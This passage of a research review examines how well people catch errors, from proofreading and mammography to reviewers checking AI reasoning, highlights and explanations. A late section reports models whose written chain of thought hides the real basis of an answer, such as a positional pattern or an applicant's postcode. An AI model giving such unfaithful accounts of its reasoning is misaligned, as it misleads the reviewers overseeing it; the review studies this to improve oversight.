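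Showing text one word at a time prevents skipping, but it can cause new reading errors if the pace is too fast. In 1987 Nancy Kanwisher showed people sentences this way, such as "When she spilled the ink there was ink all over". At 117 milliseconds per word, or about 510 words a minute, people failed to report the second "ink" almost 80% of the time. At 250 milliseconds per word, close to normal reading speed, the problem disappeared. Participants were recalling the sentences rather than proofreading them, so the study shows a risk of going too fast but doesn't measure how well the method helps people find errors.

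Some proofreaders read a text backwards so that the meaning does not distract them. By Schotter and colleagues' reasoning, this could help them catch "trcak", which is wrong whatever the surrounding words. But it should make "trial" written for "trail" harder to catch, because the reader loses the sentence that shows the word is wrong. In a fluent AI draft, that loss would outweigh the gain.

Typeface seems to have a limited effect on how well people catch errors. Heffernan and colleagues' participants searched more slowly in a narrow, hard-to-read font and caught fewer swapped letters, but their overall accuracy didn't change. *Proof-reading Monospaced and Proportionally-spaced Typefaces* found no significant difference in accuracy between typewriter-style and typeset text, though irregular spacing made people worse at proofreading.

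In the same study, people marked more correct passages as errors when the text looked typewritten, and judges rated typewritten text as needing more revision. Typewritten text may look like a draft, which could make readers expect mistakes. They would then need less evidence to call something an error (a looser criterion), although that should also have helped them catch more real errors. If this explanation is right, the polished layout of most AI output could make reviewers more reluctant to object to it.

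Spell-checkers change which errors reach the reviewer. Suppose a draft has ten errors, and the writer fixes the eight misspellings that the software marks. The two that remain are real words in the wrong place. The draft is better, but its errors are now rarer and harder to find, and the absence of red underlining may make it look finished. The experiments in Vitello's review cannot show how large this problem is, because their screens had no spelling or grammar checkers.

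### Figures and formulas

All the experiments in Vitello's review used paragraphs of prose, and the review lists tables and graphs among the materials that still need study. Numbers are often harder to predict than words. A reader can correct "the the" because only one version makes sense, but 340 and 430 may both be plausible sales figures. The reader is therefore less likely to replace a wrong number with the right one in their head, but also has less reason to suspect it.

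A spreadsheet can show the results of its calculations or the formulas behind them, and each view makes some errors hard to see. Suppose an AI system builds a sheet with sales of 120, 135, 110 and 95, and a total that leaves out the last row. The results show a total of 365, which looks reasonable unless the reviewer adds up the column and gets 460. The formula shows that the sum stops one row too early. But if a growth formula divides by the wrong cell and gives 4,000%, the mistake is obvious from the result and may be hard to see in the formula.

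Reviewers who see both views side by side have the evidence for both kinds of error, but they have twice as much to read. Neither view would be enough to catch a wrong number in a correctly built sheet. If the AI copied 95 from an invoice that says 59, the reviewer has to check the invoice.

### How many errors the text contains

Texts in proofreading experiments have far more frequent errors than good AI output would. In Vitello's review, the texts ranged from about one error every 15 words to one every 170. If an AI system writes 500-word summaries and 2% of them contain a single error, there is one error every 25,000 words, about 1/150 of the lowest rate in the review.

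The range from 15 to 170 words cannot show how the rarity of errors affects detection, because the texts, readers and types of error also differed. Vitello's list of the other factors that researchers tested alongside screen and paper includes font, page length, error type and time on task, but not the number of errors. Heffernan and colleagues put typing errors in half of their displays throughout. None of these proofreading experiments therefore measures the low-prevalence effect, and readers may miss a larger share of errors than the experiments report when a text has very few.

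The closest evidence comes from research on how people understand implausible sentences. Given "The mother gave the candle the daughter", many readers assume that the writer left out "to" and that the daughter received the candle. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* reports that people were more likely to replace an implausible meaning with a sensible one when implausible sentences were rare. This resembles the low-prevalence effect, but the participants were answering questions about what the sentences meant, not looking for errors.

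Another kind of rarity has the opposite effect. In *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia*, readers who had first seen sentences with errors were more likely than those who had seen error-free ones to interpret a later grammatical but implausible sentence as meaning something sensible. They had presumably learned to expect errors.

Both results fit the Bayesian explanation. Readers have more reason to take a strange statement literally when such statements are common, and less reason when slips are common. Fluent AI text contains few slips, which should make readers take a strange claim literally and perhaps object to it. But strange claims become rarer as AI improves, which should make readers more likely to miss them. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger in a long AI report, and neither effect would help a reviewer notice a wrong dose that looks ordinary.

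## Studies of radiologists and airport screeners

Most participants in the experiments on rare targets were students or online volunteers who had never searched for tumours or weapons for a living. Radiologists have years of practice and know that a missed cancer can kill someone. Either might help them miss fewer rare targets, so researchers have also tested professionals, in a few cases while they were on the job.

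### Test cases in a breast screening clinic

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the workload of 14 radiologists at a large American hospital. Fifty showed a cancer, and the other 50 came from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two years. The researchers gave each case a fictitious name and a medical history. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancer rare, at about 1% of cases compared with the usual 0.3%. One radiologist read each case. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but they learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it.

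Nine months after this part of the study ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session of about three hours. The researchers left out any case that the same radiologist had already read in the clinic.

| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases wrongly reported | 20% | 27% |

The clinic missed 15 of the 50 cancers, compared with the six it would have missed at the laboratory's miss rate. The 15 missed cancers were detectable, because at least one of the six laboratory readers found each of them and all six found seven of them, including a patch of calcifications 10 mm across. The difference in false alarms between the clinic and the laboratory was not statistically significant.

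The 30% miss rate is not an estimate of the clinic's usual rate, because some of the 50 cancer cases were mammograms that a radiologist had originally passed as normal, a year or two before another screening found the cancer. The sample is also small, so 15 misses out of 50 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 44%. The comparison between the two settings is more informative, since the cases were the same in both. But the significance test treats every reading as independent, although six people read the same cancers in the laboratory, so the published p-value somewhat overstates the evidence.

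### Other differences between the clinic and the laboratory

The radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in an experiment and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers, so something other than prevalence could have caused the extra misses in the clinic. Evans and colleagues reply that any such cause would have to make radiologists miss more when they believe they are doing their real job, whereas motivation should make them more careful with real patients. They add that laboratory experiments on prevalence produce the same pattern of more misses and somewhat fewer false alarms.

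That is a good answer about motivation, but it doesn't address the harm done by false alarms. A radiologist who wrongly reports a cancer in the clinic sends a healthy woman for more tests, while the same error in the laboratory affects no one. Under the ideal-criterion formula, more harmful false alarms make a reviewer stricter, just as rarity does. But a miss in the laboratory also harms no one, so it is hard to say whether the overall difference in consequences would make radiologists stricter or more lenient in the clinic. Interruptions might also raise the miss rate at work, but they are a less likely explanation here than in most hospital work because these radiologists read screening cases in batches, hours or days after the X-rays.

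A cleaner experiment would have been very hard to run. If the researchers had raised prevalence in the clinic to even 10%, the radiologists would have noticed at once. Testing 50 cancers at 1% prevalence in the laboratory would have required 5,000 mammograms, or about 150 hours per radiologist at the laboratory session's pace. As a compromise, Evans and colleagues suggest comparing test cases added to screening with test cases added to the follow-up clinic, where real prevalence is much higher.

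The results also don't show why the radiologists missed more in the clinic. Applying the signal detection formulas to the overall rates gives a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so radiologists demanded more evidence in the clinic. But $d'$ was also lower there, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8. If only the criterion had changed, a 30% miss rate should have come with a false alarm rate of about 10%, not 20%. With so few cases, the gap in $d'$ could be chance. It could also mean that the radiologists searched less thoroughly in the clinic, since ending a search early lowers measured $d'$ and raises the criterion.

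### Newly trained airport officers

In 2013 Wolfe and three colleagues reported tests of 125 newly trained officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers in the United States. The officers searched simulated bags for threats as part of their final evaluation, which gave them a strong reason to try hard. In the first three blocks of bags, at most 5% contained a threat, and the officers received no feedback. In the fourth block, half of the bags contained a threat, and the officers learned after each bag whether they had been right. Threats were rare again in the final block.

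The officers missed a larger share of threats when threats were rare, so training and strong motivation had not removed the low-prevalence effect. However, the high-prevalence block was also the only one with full feedback, and it came after three blocks of practice. The feedback or the practice could have improved the catch rate even if prevalence had no effect.

Threats were also far more common in the test than at an airport. In 2018, TSA officers found guns in about one of every 200,000 bags, which at ten seconds a bag is more than 550 hours of screening per gun. The officers who took the test had little or no experience of going that long without finding one, and these results don't show whether years of such screening make the effect larger.

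Experienced officers seem to search differently from students. Security Magazine describes an experiment in which both groups looked for particular shapes on a screen, a task chosen so that officers would not benefit from knowing what weapons look like. Students took 3.9 seconds per display and were 82% accurate, while officers took more than six seconds and were 87 to 88% accurate. A habit of looking longer could reduce early quitting, though the difference may also arise because the job attracts or retains patient people.

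### How accuracy can stay the same while misses rise

In a laboratory study published in 2003, David Gur and colleagues found that prevalence made no difference to radiologists' accuracy. They measured accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which can stay constant while the miss rate rises steeply. The breast clinic study used a different measure, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

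To draw an ROC curve, researchers ask readers to score each case by how likely it is to be abnormal. They then choose a cut-off, count every case scored above it as reported abnormal, and work out the catch rate and the false alarm rate. They repeat this for every possible cut-off and plot the catch rate against the false alarm rate. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a reader who guesses and 1 for a reader who separates abnormal from normal cases perfectly. It is also the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen abnormal case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one (Hanley and McNeil, 1982).

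Suppose a radiologist scores five cancers at 90, 80, 70, 60 and 40, and five normal cases at 50, 30, 20, 10 and 5. There are 25 ways to pair a cancer with a normal case, and the cancer has the higher score in 24 of them, so the area is 0.96. If the radiologist reports every case that scores above 45, they miss one cancer and raise one false alarm. If they report only cases above 75, they miss three cancers, but the area is still 0.96 because the scores haven't changed. The area would also stay the same if the cut-off remained at 45 and every score fell by the same amount.

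When the impressions from the two kinds of case form bell curves of equal width, the area depends only on sensitivity:

$$\text{Area} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The ideal reviewer's miss rate rose from 16% to 90% as targets became rare, but its $d'$ stayed at 2, so the area under its ROC curve stayed at 0.92.

Gur's group reanalyzed the same data in 2008 and found that the confidence scores had changed with prevalence, in a way that Evans and colleagues consider consistent with a shift in criterion. The original finding is still evidence against early quitting in that experiment. If readers had stopped before looking at some of the abnormalities, they would have scored those cases like normal ones, and the area under the ROC curve should have fallen.

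The area under the curve can therefore stay the same even when a reviewer misses more errors than before. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) object to the measure partly because it ignores both prevalence and the different harms of misses and false alarms. They also found that readers' confidence scores in a study of colon CT scans bunched into two groups, so most of the area came from parts of the curve that had been extrapolated without data.

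### Expecting more or less disease

Researchers can change what radiologists expect without changing the images. In two studies, Reed and colleagues asked 22 experienced radiologists to check 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. Before most of the readings, they told the radiologists that 9, 15 or 22 of the images were abnormal. *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* reports no significant change in ROC results, but radiologists who expected more disease looked at more places in each image and took longer. According to *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, which reanalysed both studies, radiologists spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on a normal image when they expected 9 abnormal ones and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 22.

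Radiologists spent about half as long on an image when they expected less disease, as the early-quitting explanation predicts, but their accuracy did not measurably fall. Perhaps the shorter time was still enough. Even the lowest expected prevalence was 30%, about 100 times that of breast screening, and a set of 30 images could easily be too small to reveal a modest loss of accuracy.

Other studies found changes in what experts report. *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016) used patients' clinical histories to change the expectations of 33 radiologists looking for signs of cancer in chest X-rays. Those who expected more disease reported too much of it. In *Hip fracture or not*, experts needed less evidence to report a fracture when fractures were common, while novices needed less when fractures were rare. Sensitivity did not change with prevalence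 in either group. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts, like novices, adjusted their criterion to prevalence only when they received feedback.

### Rare cancers that radiologists did not miss

Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no low-prevalence effect among radiologists. They showed ten radiologists and ten novices 2,000 single slices from CT scans of the lungs, each for up to one second. Half of the slices contained one of three kinds of lesion, and participants pressed a key to report which kind they saw, or that they saw none. The participants did not know how common each kind would be.

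| Lesion | Share of slices | Missed by radiologists | Missed by novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla, an air pocket that is harmless on its own | 40% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| Ground-glass nodule, sometimes an early cancer | 8% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 1.5% | 11.5% |

The radiologists missed the harmless lesions significantly more often than the two rarer and more serious ones. Nakashima and colleagues suggest that knowing how serious a lesion is can protect experts from the effect of rarity. Radiologists also often don't mention a single bulla even when they see it, and some may have carried this habit into the experiment, which could explain part of the result. But the habit doesn't explain why they also found more of the serious lesions than the novices did.

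The results from the novices do not firmly show that lesion rarity has no effect. Their miss rate rose from 6.7% to 11.5% as lesions became rarer, but the ten novices differed so much from each other that the rise was not statistically significant.

The task was also deliberately easy. The bulla was a black circle, the nodule grey and the cancer white, all clearly larger than the surrounding blood vessels. The radiologists had a $d'$ of about 4.5, so there was little room for prevalence to make them worse. Nakashima and colleagues thought the response keys mattered more. Because people had to name what they saw, and half of the slices contained something, "absent" could not become an automatic answer. Yet half of the searches in the Airport Scanner game also contained a forbidden item, and players still missed most of the ultra-rare ones. The game's rarest items were more than ten times rarer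 than the cancers in this experiment, and its players had to learn hundreds of items instead of three.

With practice over the four sessions, the novices' false alarm rate fell from 9% to 2%, but their miss rate stayed between 5% and 7%. The researchers think the novices were learning what a healthy lung looks like, which helps them dismiss harmless shapes but not necessarily find lesions.

### Time on task and breaks

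TSA officers work at the X-ray screen for 30 minutes at a time, with about an hour between sessions. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, could not establish the origin of the 30-minute limit. People often justify it with research on vigilance, which may not fully apply because an officer who looks away for a moment can stop the belt or run it backwards.

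The evidence on tasks like this is mixed. Speed and colleagues report that some studies of airport screening found that performance declined over time, others that it improved, and others that it did not change. In other kinds of inspection, people searching for weeds from an aircraft got worse over several hours, but people testing metal for flaws at their own pace did not get worse over four hours. According to a 1985 review, inspectors in real workplaces often search for only 5 to 15 minutes before another part of the job interrupts them. Airport officers also pause to request a bag search or ask a colleague's opinion, which may work as a short break.

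Workload may affect how many threats screeners catch more than session length does. European rules require screeners to stop after 20 minutes. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis from the University of Basel, includes a four-month field study at an airport where some screeners worked for up to an hour at a time. Their catch rate held steady when the workload was low or average, but when it was high, they sped up and caught fewer threats as the session went on. If people reviewing AI output behave the same way, a long queue could cause them to miss more errors than a long session would.

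Laboratory studies of radiologists show some decline in detection over a session. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* found that in the three largest studies it examined, readers gave fewer abnormal cases the highest score as the session progressed, more the lowest score, or both. Lower scores for abnormal cases mean more misses at any fixed cut-off.

### Reversing the second reader's order

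In England, two readers examine each screening mammogram, usually in batches covering a few dozen women. If both read a batch in the same order and tire towards the end, the last mammograms are read by two tired people. Reversing the order for one reader would give every mammogram at least one fairly fresh reader.

Suppose each reader misses 10% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 30% in the second, their misses are independent, and the clinic finds a cancer if either reader does. If both read the batch in the same order, the clinic misses 1% of the cancers in the first half and 9% in the second, or 5% overall. If they read it in opposite orders, the clinic misses 3% in each half (10% of 30%).

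Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested this idea in a randomised trial, published in 2016, with about 1.2 million women at 46 English screening centres. The centres found cancer in 0.88% of women when the second reader viewed the cases in a different order from the first, and in 0.87% when both readers used the same order. The difference was not statistically significant, and the share of women recalled for further tests was nearly the same in both groups.

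The trial gives the English service little reason to reorder its batches, but it doesn't prove that readers never tire. In the invented example, reversing the order would raise detection from 0.87% to about 0.89% of women. The trial's margin of error was about 0.03 percentage points either way, so even with 1.2 million women it could not rule out an effect that small. When two readers cover for each other, a better order can save few additional cancers. Most AI output has only one reviewer, and if that person's miss rate rose from 10% to 30% over a batch, twice as many errors would get through as at a steady 10%.

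### What each setting can measure

Field studies can show how professionals with years of habit perform when the consequences are real and prevalence is at its usual level. A laboratory session cannot reproduce nine months of a radiologist's ordinary work. The English trial also measured whether changing the reading order increases cancer detection, which is what a hospital most wants to know, and not just whether it affects attention.

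But the trial could not measure each reader's miss rate directly, because nobody knew every cancer the readers had missed. In the laboratory, researchers know the right answer for every image and can change prevalence while holding the images, time and feedback constant. Wolfe calls this use-inspired basic research, since researchers study targets that appear in 1 or 2% of images because society asks people to look for them.

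Companies that employ people to check AI output could, unlike hospitals, randomly assign reviewers doing their normal work to queues in which either 1% or 10% of the drafts contain an error. They would set these rates by mixing in different numbers of drafts with known errors, then compare how often each group misses the errors in the drafts that both groups see. Setting, pay and consequences would be alike in both groups, which would remove the main weakness of the mammography study. Measuring the miss rate in the 1% queue would still take a long time because errors there are rare, and the planted errors would have to look like real ones.

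## Experiments on how an AI's answer and reasoning are shown

Many AI systems write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reviewer can then look for the step that went wrong instead of judging only the answer. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the layout of this reasoning affects how many mistakes people catch. They gave 125 undergraduates solutions to school maths problems, most of them with one planted error. The students said whether each solution was right and, if it wasn't, which step was wrong.

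### Plain text, pseudo-code and graphs

Each student saw only one of four formats: plain text, text that appeared one step at a time, pseudo-code (lines that resemble a computer program), or a graph with arrows connecting the numbers to the results calculated from them.

| Format | Correct judgments | Faulty step located | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
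| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text at both tasks, but they did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy. No format was significantly faster than another. The paper gives the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, so at least two of the three are probably misprints, though it reports separate figures for the comparisons with plain text.

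The benefit may have come from features other than the graph. Unlike the plain text, all three interactive formats placed the problem beside the solution, summarised its key numbers, and gave each number its own colour throughout. The study also does not show which errors a graph makes easier to see, because there was no significant difference between formats for any of the nine kinds of planted error.

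A larger problem is that nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. Someone who rejected all ten unread would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups, though this wouldn't have helped them find the faulty steps. The graph did help students catch errors. Whatever the false alarm rates were, the scores imply that students caught at least 84% of errors with the graph and at most 82% with plain text. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the overall scores provide very little evidence about false alarms, which matter most when errors are rare.

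The experiment did not test how the four formats rank when errors are rare, and the ranking could change. Suppose the students with plain text caught 75% of the wrong solutions and rejected 40% of the correct ones, which gives their score of 73.5%. The graph's 85.6% could come from catching 85% of the wrong solutions and rejecting 9% of the correct ones, or from catching 90% and rejecting 54%. If only 20 of 1,000 solutions were wrong, students with plain text would catch 15 of them and reject 392 correct solutions. Students with the graph would catch 17 and reject 88 in the first case, but catch 18 and reject 529 in the second, which would make them less accurate overall than students with plain text. Students who find a mistake in almost every solution also have a reason to keep looking that a reviewer who finds one in fifty lacks.

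In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed AI reasoning in six formats to 50 participants. Participants preferred the formats that began with a plan or split the problem into smaller questions, but ordinary step-by-step reasoning better helped them detect and locate errors. With the preferred formats, they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often, and they trusted these formats while being less willing to check them.

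Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same solution, while Lim and colleagues had a model write a new one in each style, so the wording and the steps changed too. A plan also gives the reviewer more to read without bringing the evidence any closer, whereas Zhou's interactive layouts put the problem next to the solution. These differences could explain the conflicting results, but neither study tested this.

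Both studies used short solutions, typically of three to seven steps, while the reasoning of current models can run to more than a hundred. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to diagnose errors in an example of this longer reasoning. The users complained that it was long and repetitive, and several could not trace conclusions back to their premises when the model had corrected itself. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) also reports that people rated raw reasoning from DeepSeek R1 as harder to interpret and more tiring than summaries of it. Chen and colleagues built a diagram that shows the links between steps and marks suspected errors, and the 16 people they interviewed found it useful. Given Lim's results, though, their approval is weak evidence that it helps people catch more errors.

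### Highlighted facts

Highlighting can make people faster but less likely to catch an error. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had a model mark the key facts in a question and the places where its answer used them, using matching colours to connect the two. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to maths or reading questions, with up to two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them.

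| | Time per answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.4 s | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| Highlighted | 47.3 s | 84.5% | 54.8% |

One of the answers that misled people was to a question about how many field goals a kicker had scored in the fourth quarter of an American football match. The model highlighted two, missed a third in the last sentence of the passage, and answered "two". A reader who followed the highlighting would have found both field goals the model counted, but nothing would have prompted them to look at the sentence containing the third.

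By the signal detection formulas, the criterion for rejecting an answer rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 with highlights, and sensitivity fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. The highlights seem to have made people more reluctant to reject answers, and perhaps worse at telling good ones from bad. Part of this may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted an answer as rejected when someone ran out of time. The group without highlights was slower and so probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised both its catch rate and its false alarm rate.

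Whether highlights improve overall accuracy depends on how many answers are wrong. They add 5.66 percentage points on correct answers and take away 17.38 on wrong ones. If $p$ is the share of wrong answers, highlights raise accuracy when

$$5.66\,(1-p) > 17.38\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p < \frac{5.66}{5.66+17.38} \approx 24.6\%$$

Below that error rate, people with highlights make more correct decisions while catching fewer errors. If the students' rates stayed the same at every prevalence, 1,000 answers would give these results:

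| Wrong answers | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, highlighted | Errors missed, plain | Errors missed, highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 139 | 226 |
| 24.6% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 68 | 111 |
| 10% | 78.2% | 81.5% | 28 | 45 |
| 2% | 78.7% | 83.9% | 6 | 9 |

Nguyen and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate that highlights would improve people's accuracy on most of their test sets, since models answer most of those questions correctly. But when only 2% of answers are wrong, reviewers using either format are less accurate than if they approved every answer unread. Per 1,000 answers at that error rate, reviewers with highlights raise about 55 fewer false alarms and save four hours compared with plain text, but they miss three or four more errors. Ignoring the time saved, plain text is the better choice if a missed error does more than about 16 times as much harm as a false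 alarm.

Asking a model to highlight facts also made the model more accurate. Across 17 test sets, the average error rate of two models fell from 14.6% to 12.8%. But if reviewers missed errors at the rates in the experiment, more wrong answers would still get past them with highlights (about 58 per 1,000) than without (about 41).

The break-even point of 24.6% is imprecise because individual scores varied widely. The gain on correct answers could easily be chance, though the loss on wrong answers is harder to dismiss. If the gain is chance, highlights don't raise accuracy at any error rate, and their only benefit is speed.

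### Explanations and sources

The same trade-off appeared in an earlier fact-checking experiment. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which people tried to fool one another using facts from Wikipedia. Some workers saw only the claim, while others also saw Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false, or both.

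With the passages, people judged 73% of the claims correctly and took two and a half minutes over each. With the explanation they judged 74% correctly in one minute, so it looked like the better tool. The result changes when the claims are divided by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right, which it was 78% of the time:

| Shown with the claim | People correct when ChatGPT was right | People correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
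|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse with it than with no help. Adding the passages to the explanation did not help significantly, even though people given both spent as long on each claim as people given only the passages. Showing arguments for both sides largely removed the overreliance, but people then did worse on the claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly, because they had to decide for themselves which side to believe.

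By the same calculation as for highlights, reviewers make more correct judgments with explanations than with passages whenever fewer than about 30% of the AI's verdicts are wrong. Today's models are much more accurate than the ChatGPT of 2023, so the average result would favour explanations more strongly and further obscure the errors that reviewers miss.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, repeated the comparison with newer kinds of explanation and without sources. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation, and gave them entrance-exam questions that were too hard for most of them. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment. Each group had 25 people. The last three columns below are calculated from the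 published accuracy and acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Criterion for rejecting ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Raw reasoning | 76% | 45% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

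People who saw the raw reasoning were as accurate overall as those who saw two-sided arguments, at 60.4%, and about as sensitive to the difference between right and wrong answers. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only two-sided arguments improved that sensitivity. The groups seem to differ mainly in how readily people accepted an answer, which raw reasoning and one-sided arguments increased but two-sided arguments did not. Even this difference is tentative, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the gap between rejecting 47% and 53% of them could easily be chance.

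People rated the raw reasoning and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer. The raw reasoning still made them accept more answers, so reasoning can apparently persuade people who don't find it informative. Summaries had little effect on acceptance, which is relevant to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because they show users something close to a summary instead of the full reasoning.

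Unlike these explanations, sources can contradict the answer. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. For a reviewer who can't solve the problem unaided, a link to the evidence is probably more useful than another paragraph from the model.

### The flaws people notice, and a confident tone

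Some flaws in reasoning are much easier to see than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one picture and a short description of a social situation, along with an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. The workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

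| Flaw | Reported an error | Missed the flaw and still agreed or trusted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 13.0% |

Missing steps were the hardest to notice, much like omissions in clinical notes. They were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six AI models. The low detection rate may be partly due to the question readers were asked. A reader could notice a gap but not consider it a "factual or logical error", or could think the missing step too obvious to need stating.

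People who missed a flaw in the reasoning agreed with the verdict, and trusted the system, about as much as people who had read flawless reasoning. People who agreed with a verdict were also somewhat less likely to report an error in the reasoning behind it. Agreement may make people read less critically, but finding an error could equally make them agree less, and the study can't separate these two explanations.

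Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning by changing a few words, such as "might" to "definitely". People reported an error 50.4% of the time when the reasoning was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their stated trust and agreement barely changed, so a survey of reviewers' trust would not have detected the difference in error reporting.

It is less clear that a confident tone made people worse at finding errors. The three percentages seem to include the flawless reasoning, because the average for the flawed reasoning alone was about 58%. A confident tone may have made people more reluctant to object to anything, which would have reduced false alarms too. If so, rewriting AI output in cautious language would increase both caught errors and needless objections. How the two would balance when flaws are rare is unknown, because each person saw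 only one item and could not learn how common flaws were.

### Spoken answers

People also judge the same answer differently when they hear it instead of reading it. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared ratings of AI answers in text and audio. In one case, where a user had asked for an interesting fact about fish, readers preferred an answer that gave three facts, while listeners preferred one that gave a single fact. Another answer contained stray formatting marks, which listeners penalised heavily but readers hardly penalised, presumably because readers can skip over them.

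The study measured which answers people liked, so it doesn't show whether listeners miss more errors, but it does suggest that they object to different things than readers do. Listeners may lose patience with a thorough answer because they have to hear every word. A company that shortened its spoken answers to please them could remove the details that would have revealed a mistake.

### Physicians and AI-drafted messages

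Doctors in some hospitals now review AI drafts of replies to patients' questions. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. In real clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used. The drafts were usually longer than doctors' own replies and did not consistently save time, although many doctors felt the drafts reduced their burden.

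Frequent editing of AI drafts is weak evidence that doctors catch errors, because many studies measure how much of the text changed. A doctor who replaces a stiff greeting and shortens two sentences changes a lot of text but may leave a wrong dose in place, while correcting "50 mg" to "5 mg" removes a single character. Editing rates are also hard to interpret because doctors use few of the drafts and may discard the worst ones, which would make errors rarer among those they edit and send.

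Much of the other research measures the quality of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes one comparison of 20 replies, in which health workers rated those by GPT-3.5 as more readable and more empathetic than those by doctors, with no significant difference in accuracy. Warm, readable prose might make an error harder to suspect, as a confident tone may, but quality ratings can't show whether it does. The same review describes a simulation with teenagers' medical records in which GPT-4 disclosed unrequested confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases. A doctor who is mainly adjusting the tone of drafts could overlook this kind of rare and serious error, and a test with seeded errors would show how often that happens.

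### What visible reasoning can leave out

Every format in these experiments shows text that a model wrote, which may not be a full or true account of how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, researchers arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. Models often picked that position on the next question, then gave detailed reasons without mentioning the pattern. In other cases, a model made a mistake in its written reasoning and later used the correct value without noting the correction. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that some tests may exaggerate how often reasoning is unfaithful, but they think it is common enough that nobody should rely on written reasoning without further checks.

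How much this matters depends on what the reviewer is checking. If a model guesses the answer to a maths problem and then writes a valid proof, the proof still shows that the answer is right, and a graph or side-by-side layout can help the reviewer check it. But a model might reject a loan application because of the applicant's postcode and write a plausible paragraph about income. A reviewer could confirm every figure in that paragraph, in any display format, and still not learn about the postcode. Changing the postcode and running the application again is one way to test whether it affected the decision.

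## Studies of people reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI agent takes actions as well as writing text, so a reviewer may need to check the steps it took to reach a result. Many agent systems therefore show a trace, which is a record of those steps. In Magentic-UI, whose agent can browse the web and run code, the trace starts with the user's task and the agent's plan. It then lists each action with a reason for it and links actions to screenshots. It also includes a final answer and summaries of groups of actions.

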